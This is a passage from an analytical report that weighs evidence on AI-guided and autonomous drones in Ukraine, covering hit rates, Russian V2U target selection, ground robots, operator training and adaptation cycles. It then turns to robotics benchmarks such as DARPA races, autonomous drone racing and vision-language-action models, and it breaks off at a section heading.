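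Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade had raised its hit rate from 20 to 80 per cent with his products. He called the results preliminary. CSIS also interviewed him, so the two estimates may not be independent.

Neither figure comes from a controlled comparison, in which the same crews would be randomly assigned drones with or without the software and fly them against similar targets and jamming. A brigade that receives new equipment may also get new cameras and more training, and may attack different targets. Commanders may give the better drones to their better crews. What counts as a hit can also vary. CSIS notes that operators expect guided drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", not necessarily at a tank's weak point.

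The success rate also depends on which flights people count. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and loses 50 before the pilot can lock on to anything. If the other 50 lock on and 40 of them hit, the success rate is 80 per cent of locked-on drones but 40 per cent of launches. A manufacturer could honestly report 80 per cent, but a commander deciding how many drones to order would need the rate per launch.

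Sources also conflict on recognition range. According to CSIS, it grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Yet in May 2025 the manufacturer who called machine vision "raw" said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026. The drones had to detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls.

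These statements do not necessarily conflict, because the ministry was setting a minimum and a cheap analogue camera captures less detail than an expensive digital one. But a range means little without an error rate. Software can "recognise" a truck at 2 kilometres if its users accept enough mistakes, and none of these sources reports how often it picked out a tree or a civilian car instead.

### How many drones have the new software

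In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Fewer may have reached the front in 2024 because the purchase had only begun, but the 10,000 figure may also leave out drones that got their guidance software in other ways. Either way, very few Ukrainian drones had these functions, even though both governments were already talking about them a great deal.

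Nobody appears to have published a comparable share for 2026, but the number of AI-equipped drones has certainly grown. Ukraine used as many Hornets in three months of 2026 as the total number of AI-enhanced drones it began buying in 2024. At that rate it would use about 40,000 a year, or 2 per cent of drone output in 2024 and probably a smaller share of current output. The Bumblebees would add to this, but nobody has disclosed how long they took to arrive.

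Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The share of drones with such guidance may have risen much less. For example, if Ukraine launched five times as many guided drones and each was twice as likely to hit, successful strikes would rise tenfold. The tenfold figure also doesn't show whether strikes rose from 100 a month or from 10,000.

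The answer also depends heavily on what counts as AI. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said in August 2025 that virtually all of the country's "technological weapons" had elements of it. Bondar suspected that marketing was behind much of the talk about AI drones, since manufacturers need to set their products apart. An "AI-equipped" drone can be one that follows a truck the pilot picked or one that picks the truck itself, and operators need to supervise the two quite differently.

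### The dispute over machines that choose targets

Bondar wrote in a March 2025 CSIS report that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. In a second report, in April 2026, Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. The conclusion changed partly because there was new evidence and partly because the two reports used different definitions. By autonomy, the earlier report meant accomplishing goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. The later one is about drones that navigate and select targets without outside communication, which is closer to the American definition of an autonomous weapon system and easier to satisfy.

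On 18 May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert observed a group of six Russian drones, evidently V2Us, with differently coloured wings. The Institute for the Study of War relays reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day, in test groups of two to six, and that the drones attacked without an operator's final approval. The V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 still had equipment for a mobile-phone connection, but those from October and November had no means of communication. In autumn 2025 the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reported that Serhiy Beskrestnov, a consultant to Ukraine's defence forces, had examined a Russian drone that neither sent nor received signals.

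A drone without a radio link must fly without an operator, but a person may still have chosen its target, as when a cruise missile flies to preset coordinates. In a test the Kyiv Independent described, one drone photographed a parked car that people had chosen, and a second drone set out to find it. Rain blurred the second drone's camera and sent it off course for some 20 minutes, but it reached the car without help. To show that a V2U chooses its own targets, investigators therefore need to know what its software was looking for, not just that it had no radio link. Bondar relies on Ukrainian analysis of intercepted drones and on accounts of how the drones behaved.

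In May 2025, according to one of those accounts, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. Bondar takes this as evidence that the group selected targets itself, but an operator might have redirected it, since V2Us intercepted in the following two months could still communicate. She also suggests that the drones' coloured wings may help them recognise one another, but says she cannot confirm this.

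Stronger evidence came from an attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six small fixed-wing drones, launched towards a petrol station, flew in without any radio link to their operators. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people sheltering nearby. The *New York Times* investigated the attack, and *Hindustan Times* summarised its findings. Ukrainian specialists could read what the software had been trained to attack because the computers in two of the drones were unencrypted. The drone that hit the building had most likely been aiming at propane tanks.

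The drones had no remote-control mode, so in this case the wreckage did show how they had flown. Bondar called it the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, presumably with less documentation. At Zaporizhzhia, people decided where to send the drones and what kinds of object the software should look for, and the software picked the particular object. The drone probably counts as an autonomous weapon system under the American definition, since nobody had designated the tank as a target or could intervene.

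In the earliest claim of this kind, made in June 2026, a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that ten drones had searched for and killed Russian soldiers in "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to about mid-2024 and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy was not there, according to glavnoe.in.ua. Other drones flew over the area afterwards, and he reported that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck". He added that his side never used the method more widely. With no video from the ten drones, it would be hard to establish what they had recognised before they attacked, even after a thorough investigation.

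Accounts of the Hornet differ over its capabilities and how much autonomy its operators allow it. Azov's officer told Altman that it can recognise a type of target and attack automatically, but that Azov's policy leaves the decision to the operator. Janes, the defence publisher for which Rozouvan writes, describes a system for autonomous detection, tracking and engagement. A Janes expert quoted by Teslova (2026) said that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough target area and use AI to direct them onto targets as they found them. RSIS calls the homing semi-autonomous. These accounts suggest that the Hornet can work as an autonomous weapon but that Azov normally has an operator approve strikes. The operator can do so only while the drone has a working connection. The officer said that the whole process could run without a person "if necessary", so Azov could remove human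 approval by changing its policy, without changing the drone.

In June 2026 Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the defence ministry, was more cautious than Bondar. He considered target choice by the machine the immediate future for strike drones, but said both sides were still in the early stages of testing it in combat, according to prm.ua and the Croatian news site tportal. At 30 to 50 launches a day, the Russian "tests" of 2025 would have come to 900 to 1,500 drones a month. The two men may disagree less than it seems, because use on that scale can reasonably be called fielding if the question is whether the drones are killing people, and still be called a test if the question is whether the software works well enough for every unit.

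Beskrestnov also thought the Russians had succeeded in training their network. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, he said software resembling the V2U's was appearing on Molniya drones used against Zaporizhzhia. Gwara Media (2026) reports his account of V2U attacks on petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. Many public accounts of the V2U and its successors originate with him, so there are fewer independent sources than accounts.

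Later reports suggest wider use but do not show that the drones have become reliable. In early December 2026 the military analyst Rob Lee said that Russia was using AI-equipped Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia and AI-equipped Gerans, its version of the long-range Shahed drone, against Kyiv. He added that automatic recognition still made a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that a human decides whether to use AI guidance. Azhnyuk had predicted in 2025 that thousands of drones able to carry out a whole mission alone could be in place by the end of 2026. The figures for Hornets and Bumblebees do not show that this happened, because both drones can work with an operator choosing each target.

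### Ground robots

The number of machines in use can grow much faster than their autonomy. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. Some robots carried machine guns, and others cleared mines. People controlled all the robots and drones remotely. CSIS found at the time that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to give ground robots autonomous navigation, which is harder on the ground than in the air.

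In the first quarter of 2026, Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 22,000 missions, or about 240 a day. Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines were increasingly holding Ukraine's front line by then. But the mission count does not distinguish missions driven by remote operators from those the robots drove themselves. If operators drove every mission, the total would represent thousands of hours at the controls and no gain in autonomy.

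For safety, people often fired the weapons on armed robots themselves. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically. It told the BBC in 2025 that it did not offer automatic firing because the software might mistake a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian one. The company could enable the function but wanted more experience from ground units first.

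Ground robots are now starting to drive themselves. In October 2026 a Ukrainian regiment announced its first autonomous supply mission with a ground robot, according to Antena 3's *Ce este „Modelul 13”, sistemul AI dezvoltat de NATO*. The robot drove 93 per cent of a 20-kilometre route in the Kharkiv region, and an operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres. The battalion's commander wants one dispatcher to supervise several robots. If the robot's speed was constant, it drove itself for roughly 13 times as long as a person drove it, and the fan-out formula would give an upper limit of about 14 robots per dispatcher. However, someone probably watched the robot the whole way, because this was the unit's first such mission.

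## What operators and developers say about the speed of change

Soldiers and developers can describe how much a drone's pilots had to learn and whether they had time to learn it. The date of the drone's first use in combat does not show either. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Oleksandra Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre, draws on interviews with 38 people about how drone warfare in Ukraine changed between June 2024 and June 2026. An earlier study of hers covered 2022 to mid-2024.

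The participants were Ukrainian soldiers with front-line experience, people who design and build drones in Ukraine, and Australian officials and specialists. Twenty of the interviews were in Ukrainian, and none lasted more than an hour. The interviews were semi-structured, so Molloy had topics to cover but could ask people to explain their answers or give examples. She then labelled passages by subject and looked for recurring themes. The participants are identified only by number, such as P30.

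### From two radio bands to a cable

The pilot of an FPV drone sends steering commands over one radio link and receives video over another. According to Molloy, the command links in 2023 mainly used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. A jammer only had to transmit enough noise in those two bands to drown out the pilot's signal.

Drone units responded by changing frequency. By 2025 their links ranged from 300 or 400 megahertz up to 1,200. Pilots still steered the same way, but crews needed a different transmitter and receiver for a new frequency. They also needed a different antenna, because the right length depends on the frequency. A simple quarter-wave antenna is about 8 centimetres long at 915 megahertz and 25 centimetres long at 300. Crews also had to find out which frequencies were usable on their stretch of the front, where their own side's jammers could be as much of a problem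 as the enemy's. P33, a Ukrainian participant, repeated a joke among drone crews that friendly jamming is worse than enemy jamming.

The wider range of frequencies made jamming much harder. A jammer that spreads the same power evenly over ten times as much spectrum puts only a tenth as much on any one frequency. Armies needed more jammers, each with more power. A 20-watt module could work in 2022 or 2023, but by 2026 anything below about 50 watts per channel was often not worth using. Some manufacturers now build jammers that detect which frequency a drone is using and block only that one.

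Drone makers in turn adopted links that hop between frequencies. Many pilots gave up analogue video, because anyone with a receiver on the right frequency could watch it and see what the drone was about to hit. Pilots also learned how particular jammers operate. P30, whose company makes both drones and jammers, said the Russian Shtora system jams for 15 seconds and then pauses, and that Ukrainian pilots exploit this pattern.

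Fibre-optic drones, which jammers cannot affect, unwind a hair-thin glass cable from a spool as they fly. Pilots no longer have to avoid jamming, but they do have to avoid trees, because the cable snags on branches. They therefore fly slowly through vegetation, which gives soldiers on the ground time to shoot the drone down, often with a shotgun. The spool's weight makes the drone less agile and means it can carry less explosive. In some areas, old cables cover the fields and can entangle new drones. But pilots can now fly a drone down a stairwell into a basement, where a radio drone would lose its signal, or land it near a road and wait for a vehicle to pass.

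Pilots using terminal guidance had to learn when to lock on and which targets the software could hold. P30 described drones that can keep flying towards a locked target without video, "as long as the target is not moving". A pilot using this version needs to judge whether a parked truck is about to drive off before choosing it as a target. Molloy calls AI terminal guidance "immature and unreliable at scale", although she also repeats the high success rates that CSIS published in 2025 in the same paper.

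None of these steps made the earlier equipment obsolete. P33 said that radio-controlled FPV drones were still relevant, so a unit may fly radio, cable and guided drones in the same week. Its pilots have to learn the new skills and keep up the old ones.

### When the clock starts and stops

An adaptation cycle is the time between one side fielding a technique and the other side fielding an effective answer. Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the American think tank CNA, estimated that the cycle for drones and defences against them took two weeks to three months in the summer of 2025, according to an article by David Axe for CEPA, a think tank in Washington. Molloy gives a similar range, from one week to about three months, but her paper also contains several narrower estimates, including one from Artem Moroz of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's platform for funding and testing military technology.

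| What the estimate seems to measure | Estimate | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| From the use of a new frequency to effective jamming | A couple of days | P20 |
| From a new capability to a countermeasure | 30 to 40 days | Molloy |
| Major modification of a long-range drone | 4 to 6 weeks | Molloy |
| Useful life of an advanced technology | 3 to 6 months | Moroz |
| From ordering a drone to receiving it | Often 6 months | P26 |

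These figures can all be right because they measure different things. For example, a frequency may be useless after two days, while the drone that used it keeps flying for months with a new radio.

Even for a single technique, the measured speed of change depends on which events mark the beginning and the end. P30's company built its first fibre-optic drone in 2022, but 500 metres of cable then cost 1,000 dollars, so 20 kilometres would have cost 40,000. Serhiy Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist, documented Russian fibre-optic drones on 7 March 2024, and Molloy writes that Ukrainians had copied them a week later. Cable production grew only in 2024 and 2025, and in 2025 fibre-optic drones became dominant in ambushes and close combat. Copying the Russian drones therefore took a week, wide use followed about a year later, and the whole development from the first drone in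 2022 took about three years.

Copying a technique also doesn't defend against it. If the cycle ends when the other side has an effective defence, the one for fibre-optic drones may not have ended yet. More than two years after the first sighting, the practical defences were still physical ones such as nets and shotguns, and Ukraine was only testing lasers. That doesn't fit a cycle of 30 to 40 days. When people describe a typical cycle, they probably remember the quick exchanges and leave out techniques that nobody has countered.

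The CEPA article describes a cycle with clearer dates. From October 2025, Russian armoured vehicles advanced under thick fog, which hid them from drones with ordinary daylight cameras. In early November they broke into the city of Pokrovsk. Ukrainian units then fitted thermal cameras to a significant share of their small drones. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the beginning of December and fell to four by the end of the year. The peak came about two months after the first advances, which is within Bendett's range.

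It is unclear how much the cameras contributed to the fall in Russian gains, because Russian losses were very heavy that December and the weather may have changed too. Ukraine distributed the thermal cameras quickly, but the technology already existed. Pilots presumably had to learn to recognise vehicles by their heat, but their drones flew as before.

Axe also writes in the CEPA article that tactics and technology in Ukraine evolve 12 times faster than the US Army's development cycle of three or four years. That would make the Ukrainian cycle three to four months long, but earlier in the article he puts it at "just a few weeks". The difference matters to an instructor deciding how often to retrain pilots.

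### Small changes and new abilities

The shortest cycles mostly involve small changes. David Kirichenko, a war correspondent whom Axe quotes, thought a cycle typically lasted a few months and sometimes only a few weeks. He gave Russian forces' experiments with frequencies as an example of a shorter cycle. A crew can change a radio setting and fly the same kind of mission later that day.

Molloy recommends that Australia plan for this difference when it buys defences against drones. Under her "24-6-6" schedule, units would adjust frequencies and tactics every day, upgrade hardware and software every six weeks, and update the whole capability every six months. The schedule is a proposal, not a measurement of what happens in Ukraine, but it suggests that someone who changes a frequency every day may have to learn a new way of working only twice a year.

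New abilities have taken longer. Around 2023, a Ukrainian instructor proposed using small drones to hunt other drones in the air, and soldiers thought it was impossible. In February 2024, a Ukrainian unit brought down a fixed-wing drone with an FPV drone for the first time. Ukraine built 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and by 2026 they accounted for about a third of the Russian air targets it destroyed. The idea took about three years to become routine, although interceptor designs changed many times in that period.

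Interception also required pilots to learn a different job. P38, who described a brigade that uses interceptors, said success depends on the flight crew and the radar crew working together to find the enemy drone. A skilled FPV pilot who has attacked only vehicles may never have needed to read a radar screen.

### Who is speaking

Some of the estimates are second-hand. P20, who gave the figure of a couple of days, attributed it to "personal anecdotes and a lot of open-source reporting". Molloy also quotes P20 and P25 giving almost the same account of Ukrainian soldiers in the Kursk region shooting slow fibre-optic drones with shotguns. Both were describing footage, so if they watched the same videos, their agreement adds little evidence.

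Manufacturers have an interest in rapid change, because customers whose equipment is soon out of date will need to buy more. P30, who sells drones and jammers, supplies more than a dozen of the quoted passages, far more than a typical participant. As a manufacturer, P30 should know frequencies and cable prices well, but readers learn more about the war from one company than they would expect from the number 38. Moroz, too, gave his estimate while arguing for close ties between developers and soldiers, which Brave1 exists to provide.

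Molloy describes the participants, who included no Russian operators, but does not explain how she found them. Drone operators are among the first people the enemy tries to kill, so those who adapted too slowly may have died before they could be interviewed. A study of survivors could make adaptation look easier than it was.

Wartime secrecy also affects the answers. The interviews covered only information fit for the public domain, and a soldier who knows that a guidance module fails in low sunlight has good reason not to tell a researcher. Participants can talk more freely about the frequencies used in 2023, which the enemy has known for years, than about their current problems.

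Her paper also mixes interviews with published sources, some of which were dated by 2026. She repeats the March 2025 CSIS report's view that autonomy is not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine, although Bondar had reached a different conclusion by April 2026.

The biggest gap in the interviews is the lack of a common measure of speed. Molloy asked people what lessons they had drawn, so their answers are good evidence of what changed and what it meant for a crew, but much weaker evidence of how many days it took. To compare estimates, a researcher would have to ask every participant about the same event, such as when a certain radio stopped working in their sector and when they received a replacement.

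### How long training takes

According to CSIS, people can learn to operate drones with autonomous functions in as little as 30 minutes to one day. Molloy gives the same figure without a source, next to others that match the CSIS report, so she is probably repeating CSIS rather than reporting a separate finding from her own interviews.

Other training takes much longer. Molloy puts basic training for a drone operator at about 30 days and adds that real competence takes continued practice and experience in operations. P13, who had helped train Ukrainian soldiers in Britain, said FPV pilots spend 40 hours on a simulator, take a test, and then fly for 40 hours with instructors. The British Army has adopted a total of about 60 hours of simulated and live flying, based on Ukrainian experience.

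A short course in an autonomous mode is consistent with these figures if it teaches trainees only to select a target and start the guidance. Such a course may not teach them when the mode fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software switches from tracking a vehicle to tracking a nearby tree in one attack out of 50, and a trainee makes 20 practice attacks in half an hour. The chance that the trainee never sees this happen is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. After 100 attacks in a full day of practice, it is still about 13 per cent. The same problem arises with any rare failure. Instructors could show trainees recordings of known failures, if the developer collects them and is willing to share them.

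Flying skill alone is not enough either. P13 described two pilots whose school had taught them to race through obstacles. They flew very well, but nobody had taught them to fly slowly and quietly, stay out of sight and accelerate only in the final minute. They called two days with Ukrainian operators the most valuable training they had ever done. Terminal guidance software does not tell the operator whether a group of soldiers is preparing an assault or evacuating casualties. Judging that takes experience, so P3 thought a drone operator should ideally have served in the infantry or artillery.

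Instructors on both sides try to keep their courses up to date. Ukraine created a national network of certified training centres in 2025, after dozens of private ones had opened without common rules. Its instructors redesign courses based on reports from the front. Bondar describes private drone schools in Russia that continuously rewrite their courses and introduce new drones faster than state institutions do. Trainees test the equipment extensively and report problems to engineers, who can then improve it. She considers these schools one of the main reasons Russia has been able to put new drones to use.

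Her account relies on official documents, media reports, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign experts. She lists no interviews with Russian instructors or pilots. Schools and volunteers have an incentive to advertise their speed on Telegram, but Ukrainian soldiers who face their graduates have no reason to flatter them.

A new course also helps mainly the people who take it. A pilot who graduated in March misses a lesson the school adds in June, unless someone brings it to the front. Rewriting the course often could even leave pilots in one unit with different ideas about the same drone, depending on when they trained. P33 said that lessons from one unit have to reach the others quickly because changes come every week, but described this as a goal.

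### Trust and distrust

The operators whom Molloy quotes express general doubts about what the technology can do. P30 considered full autonomy extremely unreliable when the target's position is uncertain or the target may move. P38 said that manufacturers were working on fully autonomous interceptors but were "not there yet". None of the operators quoted describes switching off a guidance system, or an attack in which the software followed the wrong object. Their comments reveal little about how a pilot decides whether to trust the technology on a particular flight.

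Molloy warns that camouflage or false sensor data can mislead the software, and recommends teaching operators to recognise when this has happened and override it. Without examples from the front, it is hard to know how often they would need to.

The absence of such stories does not show that operators trust the software. They may have kept its failures secret, or the failures may not have come up in an interview of less than an hour. Pilots who distrust the guidance may also have chosen cable drones over guided ones, so they never had to switch it off. Records of which drones crews choose when they have both kinds could show how much they trust the guidance.

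The clearest account of misplaced reliance comes from P25, who had trained Ukrainian soldiers, and concerns drones in general. P25 noticed that the soldiers were extremely reluctant to move anywhere before a drone was in the air. The trainers worried that the soldiers depended on drones too much, so they strengthened basic infantry skills before reintroducing drones. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, soldiers who always have a machine's help get little practice at managing without it. Their caution may well be sensible at the front, though, where moving without a drone overhead can be fatal.

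### A "zoo of drones"

Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers in 2022 and more than 500 by 2025. Each could respond quickly to what soldiers asked for, but together they produced such a variety of models that Ukrainians call it a "zoo of drones". The brigade that P38 described uses 14 kinds of interceptor. Some of this variety is necessary, because an interceptor that can catch a fast Shahed cannot intercept a slow reconnaissance drone. Molloy reports that the industry has begun to move towards standard designs and interchangeable parts.

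A count of drone models would understate the variety, because technical teams in each brigade or unit take drones apart and rebuild them. P26 said that almost no drone is used in its original form, because the situation at the front has often changed by the time it arrives. P6 described a commercial Mavic that flies 3 kilometres as sold but can fly 15 kilometres out and 15 back with new antennas and signal boosters, if jamming does not interfere. A pilot who transfers from another brigade may recognise the drone but badly misjudge its range.

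Local modification is also one of the main reasons units can adapt so fast. A workshop that can change an antenna overnight does not have to wait six months for a new model. Since 2025, Ukrainian units have also been able to choose their own equipment in an online marketplace, partly with points they earn for confirmed strikes. Molloy wants Australian commanders to have similar freedom and accepts that their equipment would become less uniform. None of the participants she quotes mentions an accident or failed mission caused by a pilot confusing two versions, so the interviews cannot show whether this variety causes operators serious problems.

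Drones seem to have added to the work people have to do. P30 said that attacking a trench with one FPV drone requires a driver, a technician for the antennas and cables, a pilot, a specialist who prepares the explosives, a commander, and others to protect the team. If hills block the signal, a separate group has to fly a relay drone. Molloy writes that soldiers now face mental demands once typical of aircrew and special forces, though she cites no measurement of workload.

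Developers hope that software will let one person direct many drones. P11 thought an experienced pilot could already work effectively with dozens in a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another. Molloy reports swarms being used on a smaller scale. In a standard operation with Swarmer's software, an operator sets a search area and gives the order to attack, while one reconnaissance drone and two bombers coordinate their route and timing. Swarmer has tested groups of up to 25 drones. P29 mentioned claims that swarms of three to eight drones had been used about 100 times in combat, but regarded these uses as tests. Even if one pilot could manage eight drones, somebody would still have to charge the batteries, fit the explosives and drive the drones to the launch site.

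## What contests and laboratory tests show about robots' progress

Organisers of contests and laboratory tests can give machines from different years the same task, so any difference in the results comes mainly from the machines and the people who prepared them. Interviews with soldiers are a poor way to measure how fast drones improve, because the enemy, the weather and the mission change along with the drone. However, few organisers of contests or tests have kept a task exactly the same for long, and most count successes without checking whether anyone could have predicted the failures.

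### Two races in the Mojave Desert

In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $1 million to the winner of a race for driverless vehicles along a desert route of about 150 miles. None of the 15 finalists completed it, according to DARPA. The vehicle that got furthest covered 7.3 miles, about 5 per cent of the route. On 8 October 2005, less than 19 months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. To win that race's $2 million prize, a vehicle had to finish in under ten hours. Stanford University's vehicle took 6 hours and 54 minutes, an average of 19 miles an hour. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2005) reported that two vehicles from Carnegie Mellon University finished within about 20 minutes of it.

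The organisers had changed the route, so an easier road may explain some of the improvement. Still, all but one of the 23 finalists in 2005 drove further than the best vehicle of 2004, so the improvement was not limited to one team. Neither race could show how reliable the vehicles were, because each vehicle attempted the course only once. Even a vehicle with a 5 per cent chance of finishing could have succeeded on its only run. DARPA credits the races with making fleets of driverless cars a near certainty, but only a decade later.

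### Dogfights in a simulator and in the air

In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, programs went undefeated against a military pilot in simulated air battles, according to DefenseScoop (2024). A simulator makes the job easier in some ways, because it can give the software the exact position and speed of both aircraft, and a crash does no damage.

The next tests used a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, counted 12 AI-controlled flights across two research programmes between 1 and 16 December 2022. DARPA's programme had made 21 flights by September 2023. That month the X-62A fought a mock dogfight against a human-piloted F-16, with a safety pilot in the X-62A's cockpit. DARPA continued the demonstrations in 2024.

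Breaking Defense reported that officials would not release the win-loss record, citing national security. Hefron, a programme official, said that the question of who won missed the purpose, which was to show that such software could fly safely in air combat tests (Defense One, 2024). DARPA (2023) reported some differences between the early flights and the simulations, but no major problems.

A score would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the software kept changing. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights, or almost 5,000 lines a flight. The flights are therefore better evidence of how quickly engineers can change a combat aircraft than of how well it fights. A safety pilot who was in the cockpit in December and again in September may have supervised two very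 different programs.

### Drone racing

In autonomous drone racing, small quadcopters fly through a series of gates without a pilot. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) lists top speeds going back to the first annual contest.

| Year | Race | Top speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Daejeon | 0.6 |
| 2017 | Vancouver | 0.7 |
| 2018 | Madrid | 2.0 |
| 2019 | Macau | 2.5 |
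| 2019 | AlphaPilot championship | 9.2 |
| 2022 | Swift against champion pilots | About 22 |
| 2025 | Abu Dhabi | About 28 |

The top speed in autonomous drone races rose more than fortyfold in nine years, but the tracks, drones and rules changed too. Races between software and people on the same track are a fairer comparison. At the AlphaPilot competition, human pilots were still faster than software. Gabriel Kocher, a professional pilot, flew the course in 6 seconds, according to *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023). Three years after AlphaPilot, Swift, a system that University of Zurich researchers described in *Nature* in 2023, won several races against human champions and set the fastest time. But its developers had trained part of the system with motion capture, in which cameras around a hall measure a drone's exact position.

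The organisers of the Abu Dhabi race in April 2025 banned such help. Each autonomous drone had one forward-facing camera and motion sensors, and had to fly twice through 11 gates, each 1.5 metres wide. In the time trial, each AI team had 15 minutes and its fastest run counted. The best AI drones then raced the best human pilots in three knockout rounds.

A drone from Delft University of Technology, built by Bahnam and colleagues, won both events. Its best run took 16.56 seconds, an average of about 20 metres a second on the 170-metre track that *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes. In the knockout it beat three world champions in a row, but none of them recorded a finishing time against it. The drone finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and neither side recorded a time in the final. Pilots who finished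 other heats took between 19.14 and 24.07 seconds, slower than both of the drone's times. Rival AI teams' software was far behind Delft's, and two of those teams recorded no time in their quarter-finals and lost to people.

The Delft team also had to give up speed for reliability. Its most reliable control network succeeded in 38 of 43 flights, but that network's best time was about 23 seconds, slower than several of the pilots' times. The team finished third of four in a race between autonomous drones because its software could not avoid collisions.

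People have not lost every race since. *On Your Own* (2025), which researchers in Abu Dhabi published six months later, reports that a human pilot beat their autonomous drone with a time of 5.04 seconds to its 5.60. In car racing, *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that the best driverless team of 2024 was 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat, but that driverless lap times improved sharply the following season.

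### How a vision-language-action model learns and runs

A racing drone has to do one thing very fast, but factories and warehouses have many different jobs. Developers increasingly use vision-language-action models for these jobs. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American start-up Physical Intelligence built one such model.

As with RT-2, the developers started with a model trained on internet images and text, then trained it on recordings of robots at work. To make a recording, a person typically steers a robot's arms by remote control while a computer stores the camera images, joint positions and commands. People label the recordings with the task, such as "clean the kitchen", and the step in progress, such as "open the fridge door".

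During training, the model sees a moment from a recording and predicts the next 50 commands. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, of which π0.7 has about 5 billion, to increase

log π(next commands | recent observations, prompt)

averaged over the recordings. Here π stands for the policy, and the expression measures how probable the model considers the commands that the robot actually received.

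If some people grasp a mug from the left and others from the right, a model that averaged the two grasps might reach for the middle and miss. So π0.7 has a separate part for generating movements, which starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into one plausible movement.

Older models learned mostly from good demonstrations. Ai and colleagues also trained theirs on clumsy attempts and failures, and labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they set the quality to 5 and the mistake label to "false" to steer it towards imitating only the good examples.

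The π0.7 model receives images from up to four cameras, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. It returns 50 commands, which is one second of movement for most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then the model receives new images and produces 50 more. If somebody moves a mug the robot is reaching for, the robot can therefore correct itself within about half a second. For longer jobs, a second program can divide the task into steps, or a person can talk the robot through them.

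The wording of instructions can matter as much as the software. In an early experiment with an air fryer, a robot succeeded 5 per cent of the time. According to BusinessGhana, a researcher named Shi said her team spent about half an hour improving its explanation of the task, and success rose to 95 per cent. An operator who had seen only the first attempts would have badly underestimated the robot.

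### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Google's RT-1, a 2022 model for controlling robots, learned from recordings of the company's own robots. Google reported that its 2023 successor, RT-2, succeeded roughly twice as often as RT-1 at tasks involving unfamiliar objects and places.

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks has since narrowed, but it remains. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks from its training. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60 to 80 per cent on unfamiliar tasks, or on familiar ones with a robot that has never done them. They admit that it is hard to know which tasks are truly unfamiliar, because such a large collection of recordings may contain something similar.

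The researchers also compared π0.7 with ten experienced operators, who had an average of 375 hours of remote-control practice. Both folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms on which neither had done the job before. The operators succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time and π0.7 80 per cent. The operators were working through a robot, though, and a laundry worker folding by hand would surely have done better than either.

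Earlier models also behaved in ways an operator might not expect. The company's recordings showed robots putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. When researchers asked for the reverse, older models struggled because they had learned to do the usual task in that scene whatever the instruction. π0.7 followed the reversed instruction much more often. An operator used to an older model may therefore have to learn that the new one is more likely to carry out a mistaken instruction.

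Google DeepMind presented its latest robot models in July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, shows a humanoid walking to a table, picking up a watering can and putting it on a shelf. In the company's own tests, summarised in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the humanoid picked objects up from a shelf 76.3 per cent of the time but from the floor only 45.7 per cent. With more dexterous hands, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92 per cent of attempts but screwed one in in only 36 per cent. People who can unscrew a bulb can nearly always screw one in, so someone who watched the robot remove a bulb would probably overestimate its abilities.

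Parada accepts that the robots need to move faster. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* called them slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks. Drone racing directly compares robot and human speed, but neither Ai and colleagues nor Parada times a robot against a person doing the same job by hand.

### Two versions on the same tasks

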